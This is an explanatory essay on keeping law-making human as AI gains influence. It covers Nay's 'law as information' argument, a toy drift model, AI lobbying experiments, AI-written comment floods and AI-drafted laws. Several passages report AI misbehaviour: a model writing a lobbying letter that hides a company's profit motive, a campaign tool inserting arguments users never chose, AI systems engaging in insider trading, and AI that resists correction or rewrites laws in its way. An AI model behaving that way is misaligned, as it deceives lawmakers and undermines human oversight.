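# Keeping law-making human as AI gains influence over legislation

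## Why would it matter to AI alignment that humans make the law?

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to act as the people it serves or affects want. Most current work on it concerns large language models, which train on text until they can read, summarise and write documents. Companies increasingly use them to do whole tasks without supervision. Developers steer these models with a further stage of training, in which people or other AI systems grade a model's outputs against a specification, usually written by the developer. This training makes outputs with high grades more common.

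Grades can only cover the situations that come up in training, which are a small sample of those an AI system might meet. John Nay (2023) explains in *Law Informs Code* that nobody can specify how desirable the result of every possible action would be in every situation. The system therefore has to apply what it learned in training to everything else.

Nay, then a fellow at Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, first posted the article in 2022. Its starting point is that lawyers have the same problem, since the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that will happen between them, and a legislature cannot foresee every case to which a statute will apply. Law addresses this partly through standards. A rule such as a speed limit settles cases in advance, while a standard such as "reasonable care" leaves courts to judge what it requires in each case. Nay's main example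 is the duty of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or an investment adviser who must put a client's interests first. An AI system could learn that standard from past cases and apply it in situations that no contract mentions.

This would help the system's user but might do nothing for anyone else. Nay thinks that, all else equal, it would make the wider world less safe, because some users want to harm others and a more faithful assistant would help them do it. Nay therefore describes a second problem, society-AI alignment, which is to fit an AI system's behaviour to the values of a whole society. The material for this is public law, the statutes and regulations that govern everyone.

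Law has advantages over moral philosophy and opinion surveys as a guide for aligning AI. Philosophers do not agree on a moral theory and have no court to settle the matter. Even if they did agree, they would have no procedure for revising the theory as moral opinion changed. Surveys of moral judgments go out of date almost immediately and carry no authority. A democracy already has institutions that turn disagreement into an authoritative text and then amend it. Nay adds that companies fear liability, so they have more reason to pay for an AI system that knows the law than for one that is only morally good.

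Nay calls this use of law "law as information." It treats a statute as evidence of what legislators believe and value, though people usually think of statutes as threats. A ban on using a phone while driving shows how dangerous legislators think it is. The Endangered Species Act, the main American statute on threatened wildlife, reflects a view of how people should treat the natural world.

### From evidence to a rule about who makes law

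Legislators who want to keep their seats have reason to follow public opinion. Nay cites the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who wrote that they "risk their jobs by defying public opinion or simply guessing wrong about it". A statute is then something like a summary of the evidence about public opinion that legislators relied on, weighted by how far they trusted each piece. If so, an AI system can learn from statutes what the public values, but only while the public determines their content through the people it elects. Once AI systems shape the text, a system that studies it is partly studying the output of systems like itself and mistaking that for the public's judgment. Nay concludes, "Humans should always be the engine of law-making."

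Nay defines law-making broadly to include proposing and enacting legislation, issuing agency rules, publishing judicial opinions and systematically enforcing the law. Because enforcement counts, an agency that let an AI system decide which violations to pursue would arguably be handing law-making to AI, even if no statute had changed.

In the article's conclusion, Nay goes further and calls for less AI impact on law-making of any kind. Nay also calls for reducing regulatory capture (the control of a regulator by the industry it regulates), illegal lobbying and the politicisation of courts and agencies, and notes in a footnote that progress on these three would have obvious benefits beyond AI safety. Nay makes no such claim about reducing AI's impact on law-making, so the article's case for doing so rests almost entirely on the argument about evidence.

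Nay states the view less firmly in the later of two January 2023 drafts of *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), a paper built around an experiment with an AI lobbyist. In the 5 January draft, Nay wrote flatly that law-making should belong to humans alone. In the 28 January draft, the sentence begins "If we believe" and concludes only that AI influence on policy is then problematic. Nay also warned in the earlier draft that significant AI influence on law "would" corrupt the only democratically legitimate process for society-AI alignment. The later draft changes "would" to "could" and drops the word "significantly", which makes the warning less certain but extends it to any AI influence. The sentence "We should stop short of AI making law" appears unchanged in both drafts.

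These edits look more like caution about a forecast than a change of mind, because the journal version of *Law Informs Code*, dated April 2023, states the reservation with no "if" in front of it. So does *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, a 2025 white paper that Nay wrote as founder and chief executive of the company Norm Ai. It repeats the whole passage and, if anything, words its opening more strongly. In 2023 Nay was "not aiming" for AI to have the legitimacy to make or enforce law, and in 2025 Nay did "not want" it to. The white paper's conclusion no longer includes the call to reduce AI's impact on law-making, but that may mean little, since the paper is far shorter and also omits the calls to curb regulatory capture and spread democracy.

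The article also contains a small example of the problem it describes. GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote the closing paragraph, as Nay discloses in a footnote. Much of that paragraph, lightly edited, also appears at the end of the white paper, but without the footnote. Both pieces carry Nay's name, and Nay presumably agrees with the paragraph, but readers who take it as evidence of Nay's views are relying partly on a model's summary of them.

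### How far a feedback loop could carry the law

Nay gives no estimate of the damage. The lobbying paper describes AI systems that have no plan of their own but nudge debate, without coordination, towards policies that look close to what people want and are not. Nay calls this a slow drift. A toy model, which comes from none of the works discussed here, can illustrate how such a drift might behave.

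In a simple model, the public's values sit at zero on a scale, and any other number is an error. In each round, lawmakers write law that gives weight *a* to the AI systems' values and 1 − *a* to the public's. The AI systems then learn their values from that law, and the learning adds a constant bias *b*. If the AI systems' error in one round is *e*, the error in the next law is *ae*, and the AI systems' next error is *ae* + *b*. The errors stop changing when *e* = *ae* + *b*, which leaves a lasting error of *b*/(1 − *a*) in the AI systems and *ab*/(1 − *a*) in the law.

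With *b* = 1, the error in the law comes to 0.11 when the AI's share of influence is 0.1, 1 when the share is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.9, so most of the harm occurs at high shares. The harm also builds up gradually. At a share of 0.9, the AI's own error starts at zero, reaches about 6.5 after ten rounds, and eventually approaches 10. Ten rounds would take twenty years if each lasted as long as a two-year Congress.

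When *b* = 0, any initial error shrinks by the factor *a* each round and dies away. In this model, then, even very large influence does no lasting harm on its own, as long as it is less than total. The harm comes from influence combined with a consistent lean. A lean that most AI systems share would not cancel out the way random mistakes in both directions largely would.

The model also assumes that the public's values stay fixed, which is optimistic. Nay describes law as both an engine and a camera, meaning that it shapes a society as well as recording it. If the public moves a tenth of the way towards the current law in each round, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the error no longer settles. Law, AI and public opinion drift together by about 0.09 a round for as long as the process runs. The gap between law and opinion holds steady at about 0.9, so a pollster comparing the two would not detect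 the drift.

### Does law record what citizens want?

This argument depends heavily on McAdams's point about jobs, which has limits, some of which Nay concedes. Interest groups influence legislation. Law reflects the history of who has held power and is not a perfect sum of citizens' preferences. Past injustice has slowed legal change in some areas, so the law there lags behind what people now think. Nay would like researchers to find a way to weight some laws more than others as evidence of public values, and treats this as an open problem. Nay also worries that partisan polarisation could make statutes a poorer summary of what people want, but notes in a footnote that Congress had recently passed more bipartisan legislation than many experts would have predicted.

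*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by seventeen authors from law, computer science and neighbouring fields, argues that some laws entrench inequality without being openly immoral. Its example is a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak politically to change it through elections. An AI system that treated such a law as a statement of society's values would reproduce the inequality and might magnify it.

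Nay defends law by comparing it with polls, the next best source, which rarely exist at the local level, cover only mainstream issues and give different answers when the wording changes. This supports preferring law to the alternatives well enough, but it does less to show that law is good evidence in absolute terms. The threat of losing an election also constrains less law-making than the argument requires. Voters can punish a legislator for a vote they hear about, but they seldom hear about a definition in the middle of a long bill, which is just where an organised group would want its wording to go. Nay also counts agency rules, judicial opinions and enforcement as law-making, and in the American federal system these come mostly from people who never stand for election.

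Even if the critics are right that law already leans towards organised interests, AI influence could still make the law worse. If the human share of law-making in the toy model has a constant skew *h*, the error in the law settles at *h* + *ab*/(1 − *a*). The skew makes law a less accurate source for AI to learn from at the start, and the loop adds exactly as much error as before. But if the AI's bias ran against the human skew, AI influence would bring the law closer to what the public wants. Nay's argument about evidence does not rule this out, and someone who thinks legislatures are badly captured may take the possibility seriously.

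### What law leaves out, and what it cannot supply

Law varies between countries and even neighbouring states, and it has often been inhumane. It also covers only part of what people care about; most lies, for example, are legal. Critics of the proposal have therefore asked why law should have a special place when a capable AI system could also draw on novels, moral philosophy and observation of how people live.

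Nay accepts much of this, and thinks ethics should guide AI as a secondary effort where law is silent or prejudiced. Public law mostly sets out what an AI system should not do, and Nay is unsure how far it can show which goals a system should pursue for society. For Nay, law is distinctive because people who disagree about values have largely accepted legislatures and courts as the way to settle their disagreements for now. Nobody has agreed to be bound by a novel in this way, though it may be better evidence of what its readers love.

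Kolt and colleagues make a more defensible version of the claim. They describe legal alignment, the design of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, as a lower bound. They argue that complying with the law is necessary for safe and ethical AI but far from sufficient, because law encodes only a small part of a community's values. They also hold that a well-aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery. That is surely right, but it weakens Nay's proposal, because the system must learn which laws to refuse from something other than those laws. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as one source, but they warn that AI systems that pick and choose among laws could erode the rule of law.

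A further objection is that even if law is an excellent record, an AI system may understand it perfectly and not care about it. Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective, from inner alignment, which means getting the system to actually pursue it. Nay writes mainly about the first, and in the notes treats the danger of systems that seek power or resist correction as a separate problem. Critics consider that separate problem the deadly one. They argue that any highly capable AI will learn the law anyway, so teaching it the law adds very little safety. Defenders of the proposal reply that much of what lawyers know about standards exists only in their heads, that somebody still has to check what a system has understood, and that the benefit depends on people continuing to make the law.

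Developments since then have favoured the critics on the question of understanding. Kolt and colleagues report that advances in language models have dramatically improved AI systems' legal abilities, though reliability still varies by task. They also cite research in which AI systems engaged in insider trading, which more legal knowledge seems unlikely to have prevented. They suggest that AI systems might need what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person accepts law as a standard for conduct rather than only trying to avoid penalties. How to train AI systems to do this remains an open question.

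Keeping law-making human protects what AI systems learn from the law, but it can't make them act on it. This objection doesn't support letting AI into the legislature, because a system that knew the law but didn't care about it would have good reason to change the parts that got in its way. Nay mentions this as the obvious danger of AI lobbying before turning to the slow drift.

### Legitimacy as a reason of its own

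Kolt and colleagues have a similar worry, but for a different reason. They value law chiefly for the way people make it. In a democracy under the rule of law, members of the public can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. The specifications that AI companies write for their models mostly lack these features. Kolt and colleagues say that law has them ideally, or in principle. Even so, their claim is easier to defend than Nay's, because a law can have authority over people who think it misjudges public opinion.

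On this view, AI participation does harm even when the AI has no bias. The toy model does not capture this harm, because with *b* = 0 the law matches the public's values and the AI learns them correctly. But if AI systems had written most of that law, citizens could fairly ask who had made the decisions and who would answer for them. Kolt and colleagues fear that law would lose legitimacy if human participation no longer produced it, and that AI systems might not give the public the explanations that accountability depends on. They also describe Nay's worry that AI systems will help write the rules that govern AI systems, and they compare this to regulatory capture.

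Their remedy is looser than Nay's. They suggest limiting AI's role in law-making and ensuring that people keep the consequential decisions and can intervene, but they allow that the right answer may change as views about AI's place in society change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility of embracing the loop, so that law influences human and artificial agents and they influence law in turn. The danger, called legal disempowerment, is that people would have a smaller role and less discretion in legislatures and courts, and that the legal system could become steadily more alien to them. An AI system could still obey such law, but could no longer rely on it to learn what people want.

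## How well can AI lobby lawmakers?

Nay suggested that lobbying might be the first way AI influences public policy. Anyone can use an AI system to write to a legislator, but a legislature has to decide to let one draft its bills. AI lobbying means using an AI system to choose, write or send messages meant to change what lawmakers or regulators do. It differs from the lobbying that AI companies do about AI, such as sending staff to argue against a safety bill. The effect of that lobbying may be large, but people choose the position and make the case, as in any other industry.

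### The 2023 experiment

In January 2023, Nay tested whether a language model could do two parts of a corporate lobbyist's job: finding the bills that matter to a client and writing to their sponsors. Nay gave text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released the previous November, a bill's official title, summary and subjects, along with a company's name and the business description from its annual filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The prompt cast the model as a lobbyist and required a yes-or-no answer on whether the bill was at least somewhat relevant to the company, with an explanation and a confidence from 0 to 100. If the answer was yes, Nay used a second prompt to request a "very persuasive" letter asking the bill's sponsor to add provisions that would make the bill better for the company.

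Nay tested whether language models could tell if a bill was relevant to a company, using 485 pairs of a bill and a company with known answers. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so always answering no would have scored 70.9%. Text-davinci-003 scored 75.1%, which is about 20 more correct answers, and the older text-davinci-002 scored 52.2%.

That margin is hard to interpret because always answering no never finds a relevant bill. The newer model's lead over that baseline is the number of relevant bills it found minus the number of irrelevant ones it flagged. Finding 30 of the roughly 141 relevant bills with 10 false alarms would give the same lead as finding 100 with 80 false alarms, although the two results would be very different for a lobbyist. By the same arithmetic, the older model flagged about 91 more irrelevant bills than relevant ones.

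Nay describes the newer model as relatively well calibrated because its accuracy rose to 79% on the pairs where its confidence exceeded 90. But a well-calibrated forecaster that confident would be right more than 90% of the time. The model's confidence exceeded 90 on 433 of the 485 pairs, and it got about 22 of the other 52 right, which is worse than a coin toss.

Nay considered the gap between the two models more important than either score, and wrote that AI was not yet close to being able to do most of a lobbyist's job. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the forecast of rapid improvement has proved right so far, judging by the progress in AI's legal abilities that Kolt and colleagues describe. The scores concern only relevance. Nay printed two example letters but did not grade them or test them on a legislator, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the model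 could persuade anyone.

### Two letters for a drug company

Both letters concern Alkermes, a company that sells drugs for addiction and schizophrenia, and a 2019 bill on drug prices. The bill would have required the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, to negotiate prices with drug companies. If negotiations failed, the agency could have licensed competitors to make the drug. The model judged the bill relevant, with a confidence of 95, and then wrote a letter in the company's name that would have had Alkermes lobbying for lower prices on its own products. The letter warmly supported the bill, praised both provisions and asked for further incentives to negotiate, to keep drug prices in check.

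Nay then added a few sentences to the prompt, telling the model that the company generally does not want regulation and seeks to maximise its profits. Nay also instructed it to propose substantial changes to the bill, hide the motive and present the changes as serving broader purposes. The new letter still endorsed the bill's goals, but it included a request for negotiators to consider what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing, a change that would tend to push prices up. The stated aim was to make prices fair and encourage the development of new drugs.

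Nay concluded that prompts matter, because a model can take on many personas. The letters also raise the question of whose intentions they expressed. The first prompt already asked for changes that would benefit Alkermes, so the support for price controls came from the model's training, not from Nay or any instruction on the company's behalf. In the second case, Nay supplied the goal and the deception, but the model still chose the amendments, and nobody had told it to bring up marketing costs.

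Nay's stated worry is AI influence that is not a direct extension of human intentions. By that standard the first letter is more troubling, although only the second would have deceived its reader. Making the model more faithful to its client would fix the first letter but also make the second more effective.

### Drift, and what cheaper lobbying would buy

The slow drift that worries Nay would start because automated lobbying is cheaper and faster, which gives firms a reason to check less and less of what their AI systems recommend and send. Nay called this a "slow creep" in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, a shorter version from earlier that month. As checking declines, letters from many firms could share leanings that none of those firms chose, and legislators might mistake those leanings for the views of business or the public. This could happen without any firm or AI system planning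 it.

The first Alkermes letter shows what such a leaning might look like, but also suggests a limit. A firm that catches its AI system arguing for lower prices on the firm's products will change the prompt, as Nay did. Drift is more likely to survive where it does not hurt the client, for example in how a letter describes the public interest or which of two equally profitable amendments it requests. That drift could still add up over thousands of letters, though Nay does not measure it.

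Nay concedes that AI could take over routine work, leaving people more time to think about how to achieve a policy goal. It could also make lobbying cheaper, which would help nonprofits and ordinary citizens more than organisations that can already afford it. Nay adds that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write.

AI already makes it easier for some citizens to reach officials. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that lets a citizen register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. But a letter has influence partly because writing it takes effort, which shows an official that the writer cares. When anyone can object to everything without effort, an objection is weaker evidence of that. A small nonprofit that has little besides its members' letters would lose more from this than a company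 that can also make donations, so the benefit of easier access may shrink as more people use these tools.

### Replies from legislators and opinions of the public

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested AI-written letters on state legislators using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on those letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

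Overall, the reply rates differed by only 2%. They were nearly identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, but the difference was not statistically significant. Legislators replied less often to GPT-3 on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the rate was only 4% lower. Some emails contained telltale mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious.

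A reply shows that someone in the office took the letter for a constituent's, or at least thought it deserved an answer. It doesn't show that the legislator changed a vote or even read the letter. People chose the issues and the side each letter took, so the experiment tested how well AI can write, not how well it can choose a strategy. The results probably understate how well AI writes now, because newer models make fewer mistakes like the Rebecca Johnson one. But legislative offices may have grown more suspicious since 2020, and the results can't show how far that offsets the better writing.

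Research on persuasion has mostly looked at the public. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (Aoki, 2024) surveys two large experiments. In one, with 4,836 participants, messages written by AI raised support for a policy by 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale, about as much as messages written by people did. In the other, with 8,587 participants, messages tailored to the reader were not significantly more persuasive than a good generic message. Both experiments used models now several generations old, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems.

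Two to four points is a modest shift, and a legislator with staff, a party line and donors to consider may well be harder to persuade. But lobbyists can also influence legislators indirectly, by changing what voters think. The finding on tailoring matters for drift too, because if one generic message works as well as thousands of personal ones, a campaign has little reason to vary it, and any slant in it reaches everyone.

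### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Regulators often have to ask for public comments before they make a rule, and organisations were faking those comments before language models could help. In 2017, the American communications regulator asked for views on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to the Brookings article, a campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, while one student who supported it generated 7 million with a script. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model could word every comment differently.

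In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had run the email campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, and later said CiviClick had made the difference.

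It remains uncertain what AI contributed. Government Technology reprinted the *Los Angeles Times* investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the text says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive denied using any AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. It is generally hard to find out how much lobbyists use AI, because firms have reason to advertise it to clients and to play it down once a regulator starts asking questions.

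It is also unclear whether real people were behind the emails. The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two people confirmed sending a letter, and three knew nothing about one. That is worrying, but five answers are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. California lawmakers have since asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

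Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned that the government would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. But a single changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small effect from the emails could have mattered.

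Nay suggested in 2023 that AI lobbying might have more impact on state and local law-making, where fewer people would notice it. The South Coast case fits this, since 20,000 emails would hardly have been noticed among the millions on net neutrality. Similar complaints have come from other local bodies. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick was involved there too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI, ran a campaign against air-quality rules, and ten people disowned comments from it. It is unclear whether AI wrote the messages in either case.

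The evidence of AI authorship is much stronger for a 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco rules. It drew about 88,000 responses in a month, while similar consultations usually draw fewer than 1,000. Journalists at the Dutch broadcasters Pointer and NOS analysed more than 65,000 of the responses and found that AI had written 22,500. The National Committee Against Smoking, a French anti-tobacco group, gives the fullest account of their findings in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* mentions only "hundreds" of fake responses, but the larger figure fits the one-in-three share that Torbidoni (2026) reports from the same investigation.

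Almost all of the AI-written responses came from one tool, built by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops directed customers to it with a code and the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice", and showed the company's name only in small print. Customers answered a few questions about what they smoked and which issues they cared about, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Only one of the eleven issues it offered favoured stricter rules. The company said it was helping people to participate, but the Dutch advertising watchdog rebuked it, partly because Philip Morris owned and paid for the text generator, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

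In at least 50 of 22,500 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the customer had not selected. These cases are concrete examples of AI-written text departing from the views of the person whose name is on it. They are weaker evidence for Nay's drift, because the additions favoured the company that built the tool. It is unclear whether the company designed the tool to add them or the model produced them without being instructed to. Either way, the campaign as a whole served human intentions, largely the company's.

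Some campaigns that the press attributes to AI may have involved no language model. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the British health department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping to bots. Counting them would have reversed the result on disposable vapes, from about 80% support for restrictions to about 81% opposition. *The Guardian* called them AI bots, but as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) explains, they ticked boxes and wrote no text, which a simple script can do. The department removed the responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The researchers could not check the department's classification or identify who was responsible.

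Regulators can also reduce the effect of a flood of comments by ignoring its size. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who have handled public comments as American federal officials, point out that the law on federal rule-making does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and focuses more on the substance of each distinct argument. This gives some protection against 20,000 versions of the same complaint, at least at agencies whose leaders don't have to worry about re-election. It gives much less protection against an AI system that can produce hundreds of distinct, plausible objections, because officials would have to read each one to judge its merit.

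## How far are governments already using AI to write laws?

AI-drafted legislation is any bill, ordinance or rule whose text an AI system wrote wholly or partly. It could shape the law more directly than AI lobbying does, because officials can ignore a lobbying letter, but any wording they leave unchanged in a draft becomes law when they adopt it. Governments have tried or planned to use AI for jobs ranging from drafting a single ordinance to maintaining a whole country's laws.

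### A water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

For months, residents of the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre had complained to Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, that the city charged them for replacing stolen water meters. In June 2023, Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal law forbidding the water department to do this, and it drafted one with a justification and eight subsections, according to The Brasilians. The draft took about 15 seconds, according to NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023).

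In an Associated Press interview carried by the Daily Journal, Rosário said he gave the draft to the other 35 councillors unchanged, without telling them where it came from. Several committees approved it, the council passed it unanimously in October, and the mayor signed it. It took effect on 23 November, and Rosário revealed its origin six days later. Business Today (2023) reported that the council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called this a "dangerous precedent".

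Rosário did not disclose that AI wrote the bill because he thought the council would refuse to vote on it if it knew. According to a profile in To Vima, he also chose a dull subject so that the bill would pass easily. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the draft was good, since few councillors would want to defend charging the victims of theft. It is better evidence that a bill can go through committees, a full council and a mayor's office without anyone noticing that AI wrote it.

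Rosário chose the policy, but a prompt of about 50 words could not settle everything in eight subsections. ChatGPT filled in the rest and added suggestions of its own, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). An AI system that later learned from this ordinance in the way Nay proposes could fairly infer that people in Porto Alegre dislike paying for stolen meters. The details would be much weaker evidence of what people there want, because no councillor had thought them up and perhaps only Rosário had consciously accepted them.

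### Federal rules at the US Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI far more routinely. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, more than 100 staff watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's language model. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread.

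Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Zerzan said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes of that, according to notes of a January meeting. Zerzan told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, saying, "We want good enough." The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so a missed error could kill people.

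Unlike the councillors in Porto Alegre, the people reviewing these drafts would know that AI had written them, but it is less certain that they could check them properly. After President Trump returned to office, the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Finding what is missing from a draft takes much the same expertise as writing it, and faster drafting would give the remaining experts more drafts to check.

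In the demonstration, the presenter typed in keywords for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the rule itself. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into such explanations as "word salad", but federal agencies have to base their rules on reasoned decisions, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency's reasons are inadequate. If officials choose a result and Gemini then supplies the reasons, the published explanation no longer shows why they chose it. Nay wants AI systems to learn from evidence of what the people behind a rule believed, and this practice would spoil some of the best evidence.

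By January 2026, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published, according to an employee briefed on the matter. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing. Outside experts had mixed views. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense for agencies to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

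### The United Arab Emirates

Rosário already knew which law he wanted, but AI can also help a government decide which laws to change. Ohio began using AI in 2020 to revise its whole administrative code, according to *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on security researcher Bruce Schneier's website. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, claims that the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Husted, now a US senator, has proposed doing the same to federal law.

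The United Arab Emirates wants an AI system that continuously monitors its laws and drafts changes to them. On 14 April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project. The plan starts with a single map linking all federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The system would then track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, compare them with laws abroad and suggest amendments to the cabinet. Officials expected it to speed up law-making by as much as 70%, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025).

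A white paper followed in January 2026. Its main safeguard is that AI assists legislators while people remain the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* reports that the white paper also puts coherent, clear legislation ahead of "faster law". Its other principles include transparency and secure, ethical use. The office's director wrote it with three people from its corporate partners, the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. Both companies have an interest in making the project look workable.

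The system was still in development in late 2026. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said in November that the government hoped to make it available in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The 70% figure was still a target. Al Hammadi said in January that the country had updated 90% of its federal legislation, but UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) presents that as an earlier phase and does not credit AI with it. The office's visible output so far is the white paper. None of these official accounts names a law that the system has drafted.

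In September 2026 the cabinet launched a separate AI adviser for its own use, made up of 32 AI assistants. It will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and make recommendations to ministers (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Ministers may therefore soon get AI advice on bills that another AI system has proposed.

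It is hard to see how the government could cut the time needed to pass a law by 70% while putting coherence before speed. The essay on Schneier's site points out that drafting rarely holds up a new law; most of the time is spent amending it, bargaining over it and reaching agreement. If research and drafting took 40% of the total time and AI did both instantly, a 70% cut would still require officials to halve the time they spend on everything else, which is when people find mistakes and change their minds. The target is "up to" 70%, so the government could meet it on a few simple laws without speeding up the difficult ones.

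Human oversight would also have gaps. Al Hammadi said specialists would review the drafts, so they could reject a bad one, but they would find it much harder to notice a problem the system never reported. The same system would measure how well laws work once in force, so it could supply both the proposal and the evidence that the proposal succeeded. A separate team with its own data would be a better check than another reviewer at the drafting stage.

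The UAE is only a partial test of Nay's argument, which concerns law made democratically. The country is a federation of monarchies without direct elections of legislators, so its statutes were already weak evidence of what residents want before AI was involved. AI drafting can't weaken that evidence much, and might even strengthen it if the government provides the online platforms it promised for residents to comment on legislation and acts on their comments. The project is a better test of whether reviewers stay in control once a system finds gaps in the law and drafts the text to fill them, a practical question that democracies will also face.

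### What the known cases leave out

Most official use of AI is probably less conspicuous than any of this. The essay on Schneier's site describes a wide trend of legislative bodies using AI for research, drafting, translation and data processing, and mentions that the French government trained its own model to help with legislative tasks. Some politicians have also introduced bills they advertised as AI-drafted, mostly for attention. The known cases are a minimum, because a legislator who asks a chatbot to tidy up a clause leaves no public record. The Porto Alegre case is known only because Rosário disclosed it. AI-detection software is unlikely to establish how much legislation is written with AI, since legal drafting is formulaic whoever does it and people often edit the text afterwards.

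The available numbers are also weak evidence of quality. The 70% and the 80% to 90% are forecasts by people promoting the projects, and Ohio's 2.2 million words is the amount of text the state removed, which doesn't show whether the remaining code works better. A more useful test would have experienced drafters follow the same instructions with and without AI, then have other experts look for errors and conflicts with existing law without knowing which drafts used AI. For Nay's purposes, the experts should also count the choices in each draft that the instructions did not call for, since a draft with no legal errors could still contain many of them.

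### Is AI-drafted law worse than what it replaces?

The essay on Schneier's site makes a reasonable case that AI-generated law need not be terrible. It approves of Rosário's use of ChatGPT but argues that Rosário should have disclosed it before the vote. Human drafters make mistakes too. A typo in the 900-page Affordable Care Act, the main American health care reform of recent decades, nearly brought down the law before the Supreme Court excused the error in 2015. Legislators have also long relied on text written by staff, interns and lobbyists, and people will still propose, debate and vote on whatever AI drafts.

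How much AI changes depends on what it replaces. Lobbyists write drafts to favour their clients, and interest groups offer model bills for legislators in many places to copy. A councillor who would otherwise copy one of these might well get a fairer text from a chatbot, and the resulting law would be better evidence of what the public wants. A chatbot looks worse than a good member of staff, who works for the legislator, knows the local history and can explain months later why a clause is there. Small councils have the most to gain from AI drafting because they have few staff, but that also makes them the least able to check the drafts.

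Lobbyists' drafts are biased in different directions, and a reader who knows the client can usually guess which. Even when a template bill spreads the same wording widely, opponents who trace it to its sponsor know whose interests to look for. A language model's bias is harder to guess and might be the same everywhere. *Superintelligence and Law* warns of a "legal monoculture" because AI systems that draft and interpret law will probably rely on a handful of underlying models. If one system wrote a statute and another system built on the same model helped a judge interpret it, the second would probably miss the first one's mistakes.

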